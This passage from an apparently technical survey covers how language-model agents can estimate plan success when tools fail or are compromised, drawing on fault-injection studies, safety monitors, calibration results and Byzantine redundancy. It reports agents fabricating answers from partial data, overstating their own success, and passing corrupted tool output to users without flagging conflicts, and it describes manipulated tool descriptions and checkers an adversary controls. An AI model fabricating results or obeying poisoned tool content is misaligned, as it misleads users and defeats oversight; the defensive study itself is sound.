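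A rule for the writing tool would look similar: after a write, the order contains the new address unless the write fails silently. The same description can be used to predict a plan's result or to search for a better plan. But it includes only the abnormal events that someone anticipated. The language as Lee and Wang use it also allows only one action at a time, while many agents call several tools at once. Lee and Wang made up the probabilities in their example and concede that real ones are hard to find. They suggest learning them from past actions and observations, but that raises the problems with logs again.

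A language model could write the first draft of the system model from the tools' documentation. Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues list developing diagnostic models among the uses of language models presented at their 2025 conference. The draft may contain a plausible but wrong rule, leave out a health mode, or include a probability that isn't based on data. A developer can check it by replaying logged calls and by injecting faults into test copies of the tools. These checks will not reveal a fault that is missing from the draft, the logs and the tests. If the same language model writes both the system model and the plan, it may misread the documentation the same way both times, and the mistake will then pass the assessment.

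### What fits badly

Many tasks have no goal that a program can check. For example, "Write a useful summary of the market" has no final state that counts as success, so its plan success probability is undefined. A developer can still assess parts of the task that have a definite result, such as taking every figure from a current source, but a high probability of success on those parts would not make the summary useful.

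Software failures also tend to come in clusters. A silent-failure rate of 0.02 over a year may mean that one call in fifty fails at random, or that the tool was broken for a whole week. If failures are random, one failed call is little evidence about the next, but during an outage the next call will almost certainly fail too. A single prior cannot distinguish these cases, so the model needs a hidden "outage" state with its own transition probabilities. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026) takes this approach for a language-model service, using a controller that updates its belief about the service's hidden reliability after each response. Even so, an unannounced software update can make all the old probabilities wrong at once.

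Many tools return free text. Two paragraphs can't be compared by logic alone, as the numbers 10 and 12 can, so a language model has to check whether they conflict. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), a language model searches for small groups of claims that cannot all be true, and a hitting-set calculation then selects which claims to remove. The calculation is sound only if the language model found the right conflicts. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider language models unreliable as sole judges. They first convert an agent's trajectory into a structured form and then use a language model to check it against stated properties.

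A probabilistic alternative is to measure how surprising a tool's return is. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compare how likely a return is given only the tool's specification with how likely it is given everything that has happened so far. They also measure how uncertain the agent is about its next action. They conclude that reliably diagnosing the type of failure requires several such signals together.

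With many tools, the number of states becomes unmanageable, as it does with many machines. It helps to model only the tools in the plan, as the Munich group did with machines, but the model also has to represent the records, just as the factory's model represents products. If the tool that writes an address fails silently, the order still contains the old address, and a healthy reading tool will later return it.

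The Munich researchers assumed that the plan was sound, but a language model may choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong value. The planner is easy to treat as another component if its mistakes are independent of the tools' faults. If it enters the wrong address in 5 per cent of runs, the plan's success probability falls from 0.931 to 0.884. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a fault model that covers the language model, its safety filters and the links between agents as well as the tools.

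The planner's mistakes depend on how its tools fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the type of tool fault affected how an agent failed more than the choice of language model did. Agents tended to invent answers when a tool returned partial data, and to report honestly when it returned an outright refusal. The planner's probability of error therefore has to be conditional on the tools' health modes, which requires many more probabilities.

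Early mistakes also cause later ones. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures this by scoring each call twice, once after a correct history and once after the agent's own earlier calls. It also describes an attempt to fit a simple model of how severe the mistakes were and how often the agent recovered, which failed because the scoring rule determined both parameters regardless of the data. A planner's fault model can therefore contain numbers that look precise but reflect only how the agent was scored.

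### The closest published work

No published system seems to track the health modes of a language-model agent's tools and use them to calculate the probability that a plan will succeed, although research on agent failures is growing quickly and one may exist. Several projects from 2026 use parts of the method.

The nearest Bayesian work is by Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*. Their controller tracks the probability that a piece of code is correct. It can consult cheap critics, such as public tests or a second language model, ask for a revised version, pay for a full verification, or stop. Each critic has one probability of passing correct code and another of passing faulty code, both estimated from examples with known answers. The language model that writes the code is fallible too. If b is the current probability that the code is correct,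 the probability after a revision is

new b = b × (1 − chance of breaking correct code) + (1 − b) × (chance of fixing faulty code)

This is the prediction step for a belief state, and Bayes' rule updates that belief after each critic's verdict. The hidden state includes only the condition of the code, and the critics' error rates are fixed, so the controller allows for a noisy critic but not for one that has broken since its error rate was measured.

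Suppose that a program has a 0.4 chance of being correct and passes three independent critics, each of which passes 90 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of faulty ones. The probability that the program is correct rises to 0.98. If all three critics run on one server, which has a 0.05 chance of a fault that makes them all report a pass regardless of the code, the probability rises only to just under 0.90. In one of the cost settings that Papamarkou and colleagues use, a verified solution is worth 100 and a verification costs 90. Verifying the program would then have an expected gain of about 8 if the server were sound, but it has a slight expected loss once the possible fault is included.

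Conflicts and hitting sets appear mostly in work that explains a failure after the run. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) replays failed runs with some events corrected and lists every smallest set of corrections that makes the run succeed. Unlike a ranking of suspects, this list shows whether two events must both be corrected or whether correcting either one is enough. It is complete only for the events and set sizes the developer chose to consider. *BLADE* (2026) cites Reiter's theory and examines how agents pass information to each other. It treats the resulting blame as evidence that can be revised, because a later step may have repaired an early mistake. *OntoAct* (2026) draws on de Kleer and Williams for the reverse task of using agents to diagnose faulty machines.

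*When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tests hitting sets on a simulated agent that sets hotel prices. The components are 24 regions of the agent's pricing policy, defined by the time, the rooms left and the state of the market. In all 12 scenarios examined, an exact hitting-set search chose the same components as a simple greedy method. The probes had changed one component at a time, so the conflicts already identified the faulty component without a search.

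The data also has a more basic limit, because a fault in a region that the agent rarely enters leaves no trace in its behaviour. The diagnosis program therefore first checks whether the agent has visited a region often enough, and gives no verdict if it hasn't. Of 72 combinations of region and market demand, 55 passed this check. The same limit applies to tools. If an agent has called its database a thousand times but has never called its payment tool, a log without errors is no evidence that the payment tool works. The estimate for a plan that ends with a payment then has to rely on the prior probability that the payment tool is faulty.

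## What experiments on language-model agents show

An explicit fault model is most useful if agents often fail to notice broken tools or misjudge their own chances of success. Researchers tested for both problems in 2025 and 2026. They also built monitors that learn from an agent's past runs, and programs that search a failed run for the cause of the failure.

### What agents do when a tool breaks

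To study broken tools, researchers use a program that sits between the agent and its tools and replaces a tool's true output with a fault at a chosen call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes 1,920 such trials, a fifth of them without a fault. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Three of the four types of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. The fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent.

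Two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently even if nothing breaks. The last column of the table therefore shows how often a run ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run:

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
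| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed explicit errors much more often than silent ones, and some of the 58.8 per cent may be false alarms, since agents also reported problems when the call had succeeded. We can treat the agent's comments as a noisy sensor and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that a tool has a prior of 0.05 of returning a wrong value. If the agent reports a problem, the posterior is

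(0.05 × 0.588) / (0.05 × 0.588 + 0.95 × 0.268) ≈ 0.10

If the agent reports nothing, the probability of a fault falls only to 0.03, so its silence is weak evidence that its tools work. These rates are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed.

Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state. Each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally, so an agent could recover from a timeout by trying again. The wrong value had little effect on the final state, partly because that state does not include what the agent tells the user. For example, an agent that reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user leaves the bank's records unchanged.

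*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* grades the answers themselves. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs:

| Agent | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

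Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave false answers more than three times as often. It would therefore be much worse for an operator who loses more from a false answer than from a failure the agent admits.

False answers were most common, at 38.3 per cent, when a tool returned only part of the data. For example, an agent that receives half the rows of a table may report total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure is 48,750. In 91 per cent of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. These faults were persistent, so the agent needed a different source, and repeating the call would not have repaired the data.

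Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, also found that retrying overcomes some faults but not others. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. With stale data, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy the researchers tried.

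In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, telling agents to check every result did not help much, and they still detected about 60 per cent of wrong values. Models with an extra reasoning phase noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one. They changed their next action more often but did not recover more often.

A separate monitor worked better in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. It combined a stronger language model with code that compared the figures in the answer with what the tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. However, the code cannot detect that a tool has returned only half the rows, because the sum in the answer still matches those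 rows. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as an independent row count, can expose the error.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in whether the agent saw any evidence that contradicted the fault. If it saw none, a diagnostic program given the same returns could not have identified the fault either, and would have to rely on the prior.

### Monitors that learn from past runs

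A monitor can also learn how an agent usually behaves and warn when a run is likely to end badly. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is one state.

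The program then counts how often each state led to every other state in past runs. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", a probability of about 17 per cent. The program also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that unseen transitions do not get a probability of zero. If the robot has left a state 30 times and three next states are possible, one that has never followed that state gets a probability of 1/33, or about 0.03.

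A model checker uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot never reaches an unsafe state. The program can store this value for every state in advance, as with the cutter's chances of survival. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

Wang and Wei measured warning times on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. They used seven scenarios that each led to a collision or a broken traffic rule, plus a set of safe runs:

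| Threshold for staying safe | Average warning time across the scenarios | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor gave a warning in all seven scenarios. But at the only threshold without false alarms, three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation, which may be too late to act. Seven scenarios are also too few to estimate well how often the monitor would miss a violation. If we treat each as an independent trial, the miss rate could be as high as 35 per cent.

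The language-model agent in the study was GPT-4o mini, which controlled a simulated household robot. Wang and Wei give no false-alarm rate for it, but their totals allow a rough estimate. Without the monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and 59.4 per cent completed the task. These add up to 100 per cent, so a run that the monitor stopped would presumably have ended in one of those two ways. The last two columns follow from this assumption:

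| Stop the run below | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs missed | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 72% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 53% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 6% | 82% |

The monitor prevented nearly all unsafe runs only by stopping most of the good ones. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider was a better compromise. With this approach and a threshold of 0.9, 14.1 per cent of runs were unsafe and 47.7 per cent were completed.

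Wang and Wei learned each model from only 30 runs. For the household tasks, they calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. The monitor also treats its observations as correct, because its states have no health modes for sensors. If the stove's sensor were stuck at "off", the monitor would look up the wrong state and might report that the robot was safe to leave.

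Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead use the language model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes before each action. Their detector measures how far these are from the activations in successful runs. They tested it on 660 customer-service runs and measured its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The detector reached 0.79, but counting the steps in each run reached 0.72. For failures without any tool error, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.62. The detector scores finished runs, so these results do not show how early it could give a warning.

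### Agents' estimates of their own success

A simpler alternative is to ask the agent for its probability of success. Such estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, the agent completes 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The *Brier score* measures how far estimates are from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes five. If it gave every task a probability of 0.8, its squared error is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, and its Brier score is 0.34. If it gave every task 0.5, its score is 0.25, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. If it gave 0.9 to the five tasks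 it completed and 0.1 to the others, its score is 0.01.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models for such estimates on 100 programming tasks. Before the work started, a separate copy of the model looked at the task and the code. Afterwards, another copy reviewed the proposed change. In a second version of this review, it had to look for bugs first. The last column below, calculated for comparison, gives the Brier score for always stating the model's actual success rate.

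| Model | Actual success | Average estimate in ordinary review | Brier before | Brier, ordinary review | Brier, bug-finding review | Brier, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Every set of estimates scored worse than the constant estimate. An operator would not know the exact rate in advance but could estimate it from earlier tasks. Overconfidence on this scale can reverse a decision. Given the robot arm's gains and losses, continuing is worthwhile if the probability of success is above 2/3. An estimate of 73 per cent is above that threshold, but if the true chance is 35 per cent, continuing has an expected value of −0.95.

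The models were also poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. In the ordinary review, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. It was slightly higher for estimates made before the work started, at 0.53 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. Confidence fell during most GPT and Claude runs, but by nearly the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed.

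Looking for bugs improved calibration, but partly because it made the reviewer more pessimistic overall. With GPT, estimates fell equally for good and bad changes. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to match the actual success rates reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad changes, which suggests that the reviewer had found real problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

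Using a different company's model as the reviewer does not reliably solve the problem either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74 per cent in its own changes and 51 per cent in Gemini's, but Gemini's was 72 per cent in its own changes and 91 per cent in GPT's. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with three other ways of asking agents for their confidence. It concludes that the estimates can help rank attempts but need rescaling before they are used as probabilities.

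Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed. The reward for each estimate was one minus its squared error, so the average reward was highest when the model stated the true probability. On recorded runs of three simulated tasks, training raised the AUROC of the estimates from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, but some of the improvement from training remained after Hathidara controlled for both.

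On live tasks, the trained agent's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This difference matters for tool faults because a database that goes stale during one attempt makes that attempt more likely to fail without making the task harder.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

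After a failure, developers want to know which agent or step caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from systems of several cooperating agents. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

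GPT-4o then tried to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the logs. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. Reading one step at a time was the best method for finding the decisive step, but it succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Some of the logs came from systems designed by a program and had at most ten steps. Guessing a step at random in these logs is right 19 per cent of the time, and all three methods tested did worse than that when they did not have the correct answer to the original task.

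Later methods are better but still miss most decisive steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists one method, SDBL, that finds 28 to 40 per cent of them, depending on the type of system. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method comes within three steps of the decisive step about 60 per cent of the time, though a three-step margin is not very precise in a log of ten steps.

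A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the need for expert judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. But inserting an error can leave a trace that reveals its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one game-playing agent, no reasoning appeared after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identifies the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Shortcuts like this may help explain why *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly saturated.

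Naagarajan and Streif found that, in several sets of runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. They also replayed 596 failed runs from their own customer-service experiments, and only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped before finishing, so there was no wrong action to find, and the label marked the point where it stopped.

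Even perfect attribution would not predict whether a plan will succeed. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 runs fail and that stale data caused 60 of the failures. If 300 runs contained stale data but most did not depend on it, then stale data caused 60 per cent of failures, but only 20 per cent of the runs that contained it failed because of it. An attribution benchmark that contains only failed runs cannot provide the 20 per cent figure. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro does not test whether a program can predict failure during a run without raising too many false alarms. Attribution also uses the complete log, including evidence that appeared only after it was too late to change the plan.

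### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an explicit fault model's estimate of success with the agent's own on the same tasks and injected faults. The two fault-injection studies with detailed results recorded what agents noticed or answered. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates but injected no faults. Wang and Wei calculated probabilities from past behaviour, without modelling broken tools or asking the agent for an estimate.

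Researchers could use the existing fault-injection programs to make the comparison. At a fixed point in each run, the agent would state its probability of success. A diagnostic program would calculate the plan success probability from the same tool returns, using failure rates estimated from separate runs. The researchers would then compare the two Brier scores with each other and with the score from always predicting the average success rate.

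Such a test would also need to include some faults that the fault model leaves out. If a plan's true success probability is p and the estimate is c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

In the earlier address example, the plan's success probability was 0.171 after the reading tool returned a wrong test value. If that figure is right, the expected Brier score is 0.14 for a program that calculates it and 0.54 for an agent that still states 0.8. A program whose fault model did not include stale data would put the success probability at 0.98 and have an expected score of 0.80, which is worse than the agent's.

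## Tools that are compromised rather than broken

An adversary chooses how a *compromised component* behaves, and the choice can depend on what the plan is for. By contrast, a cutter goes blunt at the same rate whatever product it is cutting, and a cache is as likely to hold an old address for an important order as for a trivial one. According to *Survivability and the Impact of Fault Models*, part of the book *Information Assurance*, early research on dependable systems attributed faults mainly to failing parts, accidents and environmental influences, and addressed malicious behaviour only later.

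### Choices instead of failure rates

A failure rate estimated from past calls is useful when the next call resembles the earlier ones. An adversary can make a tool work correctly a thousand times and misbehave on the one call that matters. A thousand clean calls are good evidence that random failures are rare, but hardly any evidence that the tool hasn't been compromised in this way.

Passing a test can slightly raise the probability that a tool is compromised. Suppose the address-reading tool from the earlier example has a prior probability of 0.05 of being stale and 0.01 of being compromised. The agent uses it to read the test record, whose correct value is published elsewhere. A sound tool returns that value with probability 0.99, and a stale one with probability 0.1. A compromised tool always returns it, because the adversary can look up the published value too. A correct answer therefore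 lowers the probability that the tool is stale to 0.005, but raises the probability that it is compromised from 0.0100 to 0.0106.

The prior probability that a tool is compromised depends on who might gain from compromising it, so it can differ between two plans that use the same tool. *Active Trust Management for Autonomous Adaptive Survivable Systems (ATM's for AAss's)* (Shrobe and Doyle, 2001) illustrates this with a fictional computer called Harding. Outsiders tried to guess Harding's passwords, and weeks of quiet followed. Now another machine has crashed, and its work must move to a different computer. In one version, the intruders only wanted free storage for pirated software, and Harding can safely take over the work. In the other, the software protects an embassy at a time of international tension, and the earlier attacks were of a kind that can give an intruder full control. The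 work should then go to a machine other than Harding, even if that machine is much busier.

### A checker under the same control

In the address example, a bad test result left the first reader probably stale and reduced the plan's success probability to 0.171. Suppose that the agent runs the plan with this reader anyway, and a checking tool then reports "pass". A working checker is always right, but this one has a prior of 0.03 of being stuck at "pass". If its faults are independent of the other tools' faults, Bayes' rule gives

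Pr(success | pass) = 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.829 × 0.03) ≈ 0.873

Suppose that whatever corrupted the reader also controls the checker. The checker then reports "pass" both when the plan has succeeded and when the reader is corrupt. That covers nearly every case, so a "pass" provides almost no information and the success probability stays at 0.171.

An operator will usually be unsure which case applies. The table shows the result for different chances that the cause of a corrupt reader also controls the checker:

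| Chance of shared control | Success probability after "pass" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.873 |
| 0.01 | 0.839 |
| 0.1 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.171 |

Adding more checkers does not solve this. If there is a 0.1 chance that one adversary controls the reader and every checker, the success probability cannot rise above 0.674, no matter how many "pass" reports there are.

Shared control can make a plan more or less likely to succeed, depending on whether the plan needs every tool or only one. Suppose two tools each have a 0.1 chance of being compromised. A plan that needs both succeeds with probability 0.81 if the compromises are independent and 0.90 if they always occur together. For a plan that can use either tool and will detect a compromised one, the corresponding probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much a backup helps when compromises tend to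 occur together.

### Two situations that look the same

In one situation, the order contains the customer's current address and every tool works. The reader returns that address and the checker reports "pass". In another, the order contains an old address, and an adversary who controls both tools makes them return the same outputs. A diagnostic program that receives only these outputs must reach the same verdict in both situations, so it will be wrong in one.

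When a compromised tool produces outputs that a working tool could also produce, no consistency test can tell the two apart, however detailed the system model is. Diagnosis starts from a conflict between the observations and the assumption that everything works, and here there is no conflict. The program can use prior probabilities to rank one explanation above the other, or it can obtain an observation that the adversary does not control.

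*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a version of this for physical systems with attacked sensors. If two different states could each explain the readings with no more than the permitted number of attacked sensors, no method can always recover the true state. The adversary in this argument has to know what a healthy system would show and control enough components to imitate it wherever the difference would be visible, which redundancy can make harder.

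### How many readings are enough

When several tools report the same quantity and up to s of them may be compromised, detecting a false value takes readings from s + 1 tools. With only s, the adversary may control all of them and make them agree on a false value. With s + 1, at least one is uncompromised, so they cannot all report the same false value.

Recovering the true value when s tools are compromised takes 2s + 1 readings. With only 2s, half may give the old address and half the new one, and either half could be false. One more reading guarantees that most are correct. With one compromised tool, it takes two readings to detect a false value and three to correct it, and with two compromised tools it takes three and five.

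These numbers rely on honest tools always agreeing, so a stale reader also counts towards s. They also count separate points of control. If five readers all get their data from one supplier, an adversary who controls the supplier controls all five.

Voting doesn't work for sensors that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. Fawzi and colleagues describe such a system with linear equations and let an attacked sensor report any value. They show that a program can correct q attacks exactly when any two different starting states would produce different readings at more than 2q sensors during the observed period. If two states differ at only four sensors, an adversary who controls two of those can make them match the wrong state, so that two sensors support each state. With five sensors, the program can correct at most two attacks, and at most one if some pair of states differs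 at only three or four.

Fawzi and colleagues' best method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the readings, which is the same as finding the diagnosis with the fewest faults. A limit on the number of attacks justifies this preference, rather than the small independent priors used for the multiplier circuit. Fawzi and colleagues explicitly decline to assign probabilities to the attacks. The search is NP-hard, so they also propose a faster approximation that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. An agent's software tools rarely follow known linear equations, but the counting argument applies to them too.

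More redundancy is necessary when several parties must agree. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. One lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from the other lieutenant. He cannot tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. If messages are unsigned, agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the generals can agree despite any number of traitors.

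A single agent that reads every tool directly needs only the 2s + 1 readings. The larger number matters for a group of agents, because a compromised tool can show one agent the old address and another the new one. Agreement doesn't make the shared value true. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method can only ensure that all the working processors use the same input, even if it came from a faulty device.

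### What diagnosis without fault models covers

The original form of model-based diagnosis partly covers hostile behaviour, because it has no fault models and so allows a failed component any behaviour. If the readings show that M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be working, that conflict holds whether the cause is wear, a bug or an attack. Adding a list of fault models could exclude hostile behaviour that the original form allows.

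However, the logic gives no probability for this behaviour, and the usual substitutes are wrong for an adversary. One substitute assumes that a broken component produces all outputs equally often. With 20 possible outputs, a reading that matches the prediction then lowers the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.0005. An adversary who wants to stay hidden will choose the matching output every time, so the same reading leaves the probability of a compromise at 0.01. Multiplying independent priors also makes a coordinated attack look far too improbable, as it does with any failures that share a cause.

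*Self-Adaptive Systems for Information Survivability* (Shrobe, Laddaga and colleagues, 2007) describes AWDRAT, a program designed to supply the missing probabilities. It intercepts another program's actions and compares them with a model of the intended behaviour. When the actions don't match the model, AWDRAT builds a Bayesian network. The network links possible attacks to the files, data and code they could corrupt, and links these resources to the observed misbehaviour, so one attack can explain several failures.

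AWDRAT then chooses how to continue. It calculates each available method's probability of success as the joint probability that all the resources the method needs are uncompromised, and weighs the method's benefit against the harm failure would cause. This is close to plan assessment, but AWDRAT evaluates one method at a time instead of a long schedule.

In tests on a military flight-planning program, AWDRAT detected and correctly diagnosed 91 per cent of the simulated violations and raised no false alarms. But the researchers had inserted these violations by hand or chosen them at random. An adversary who discovered which violations AWDRAT missed could keep using those, which would make the 91 per cent figure irrelevant. Human attackers did test a companion program that blocks harmful commands from authorised users. In 14 attempts to cause harm or provoke a false alarm, they succeeded once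 at each.

### The lowest success over possible compromises

An operator who has no credible probability for an attack can instead set a limit s on the number of compromised components and calculate the worst case:

lowest success = minimum over C of Pr(G | o, M, C)

Each C is a set of at most s components together with a behavior for them that is consistent with the observations. Ordinary faults keep their probabilities, and only the adversary's choices are treated as worst-case.

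In the address example, suppose the agent can use one, three or five fresh readers and accepts the majority's answer. Each honest reader has an independent 0.05 chance of being stale. The writer works with probability 0.98, and we assume for now that the adversary cannot compromise it. Compromised readers return the same outdated address as stale ones.

| Readers used | None compromised | Up to one compromised | Up to two compromised |
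|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.931 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.840 |

Using five readers instead of one raises the probability of success without an attack only from 0.931 to 0.979, but the plan can still succeed if two readers are compromised.

If the adversary can also compromise the writer, every figure in the last two columns becomes 0. Any plan that depends on a single component the adversary might control also has a worst case of 0. An operator who required a worst case above 0 would have to reject most ordinary plans.

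The observations can help only in combination with the limit s. Suppose that at most one component is compromised, that honest readers are never stale, and that one of three readers disagrees with the other two. The disagreeing reader must be the compromised component, so the writer is honest and the lowest probability of success rises from 0 to 0.98. If all three readers agree, the adversary may still control the writer, and the lowest probability remains 0. Evidence of an attack can therefore make the plan look safer. But if the limit of one is wrong, an adversary who controls two components could deliberately expose a reader to make the writer look trustworthy.

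The worst-case rule can also be much too cautious. If the chance of an attack is 0.01 and any attack defeats the plan, the one-reader plan succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.931 = 0.922. The worst-case rule would still stop the plan, even though continuing would be worth 0.77 and stopping would be worth 0, using the robot arm example's values of 1 for a success and −2 for a failure.

A compromise between the two approaches is to calculate how likely an attack must be to change the decision. With those gains and losses, the agent should continue if the success probability is above 2/3, so stopping is better only if the chance of an attack exceeds 28 per cent. If the loss from a failure is 10 instead of 2, this limit falls to 2.4 per cent. The operator still has to judge whether the chance of an attack is above the limit, but this is easier than choosing an exact prior.

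### How agents respond to manipulated tools

An agent learns about its tools partly from their descriptions, which an adversary may have written. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulated descriptions with 45 real servers and 353 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Across 20 model settings, the manipulation succeeded in 36.5 per cent of cases on average and in 72.8 per cent for the most vulnerable model. Every model refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

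In these tests, the manipulated description changed how the agent used other tools, and the tool it belonged to never had to run. This is a problem for the Munich group's practice of modelling only the components that a plan uses. For an agent, the system model should include every tool whose description the language model reads.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted outputs from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, agents adopted the corrupted content more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0 per cent of the time with web search. They often did so even when they could answer correctly without the tool. Some agents questioned the output in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, but still gave the user the false content. Their answers rarely mentioned the conflict, so a monitor that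 reads only the final answer would usually miss it.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistent misleading feedback from a tool could leave an agent worse off than an otherwise identical agent without the tool. An agent that gave the tool's output its proper weight would not do worse on average, because it could ignore the output. An operator or a decision program should therefore consider continuing without the suspect tool as one option.

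*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only at a particular final call. Its benchmark has 1,970 such cases with matching safe versions. Language models not trained on the task failed at judging which calls to allow. The best defence was a trained model that received a summary of three trial calls and the proposed final call. It allowed 4.2 per cent of the malicious calls and blocked 5.0 per cent of the safe ones.

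They score a defence in a way that penalises excessive caution too:

score = 100 − 2 × (% of malicious calls allowed) − 1.5 × (% of safe calls blocked)

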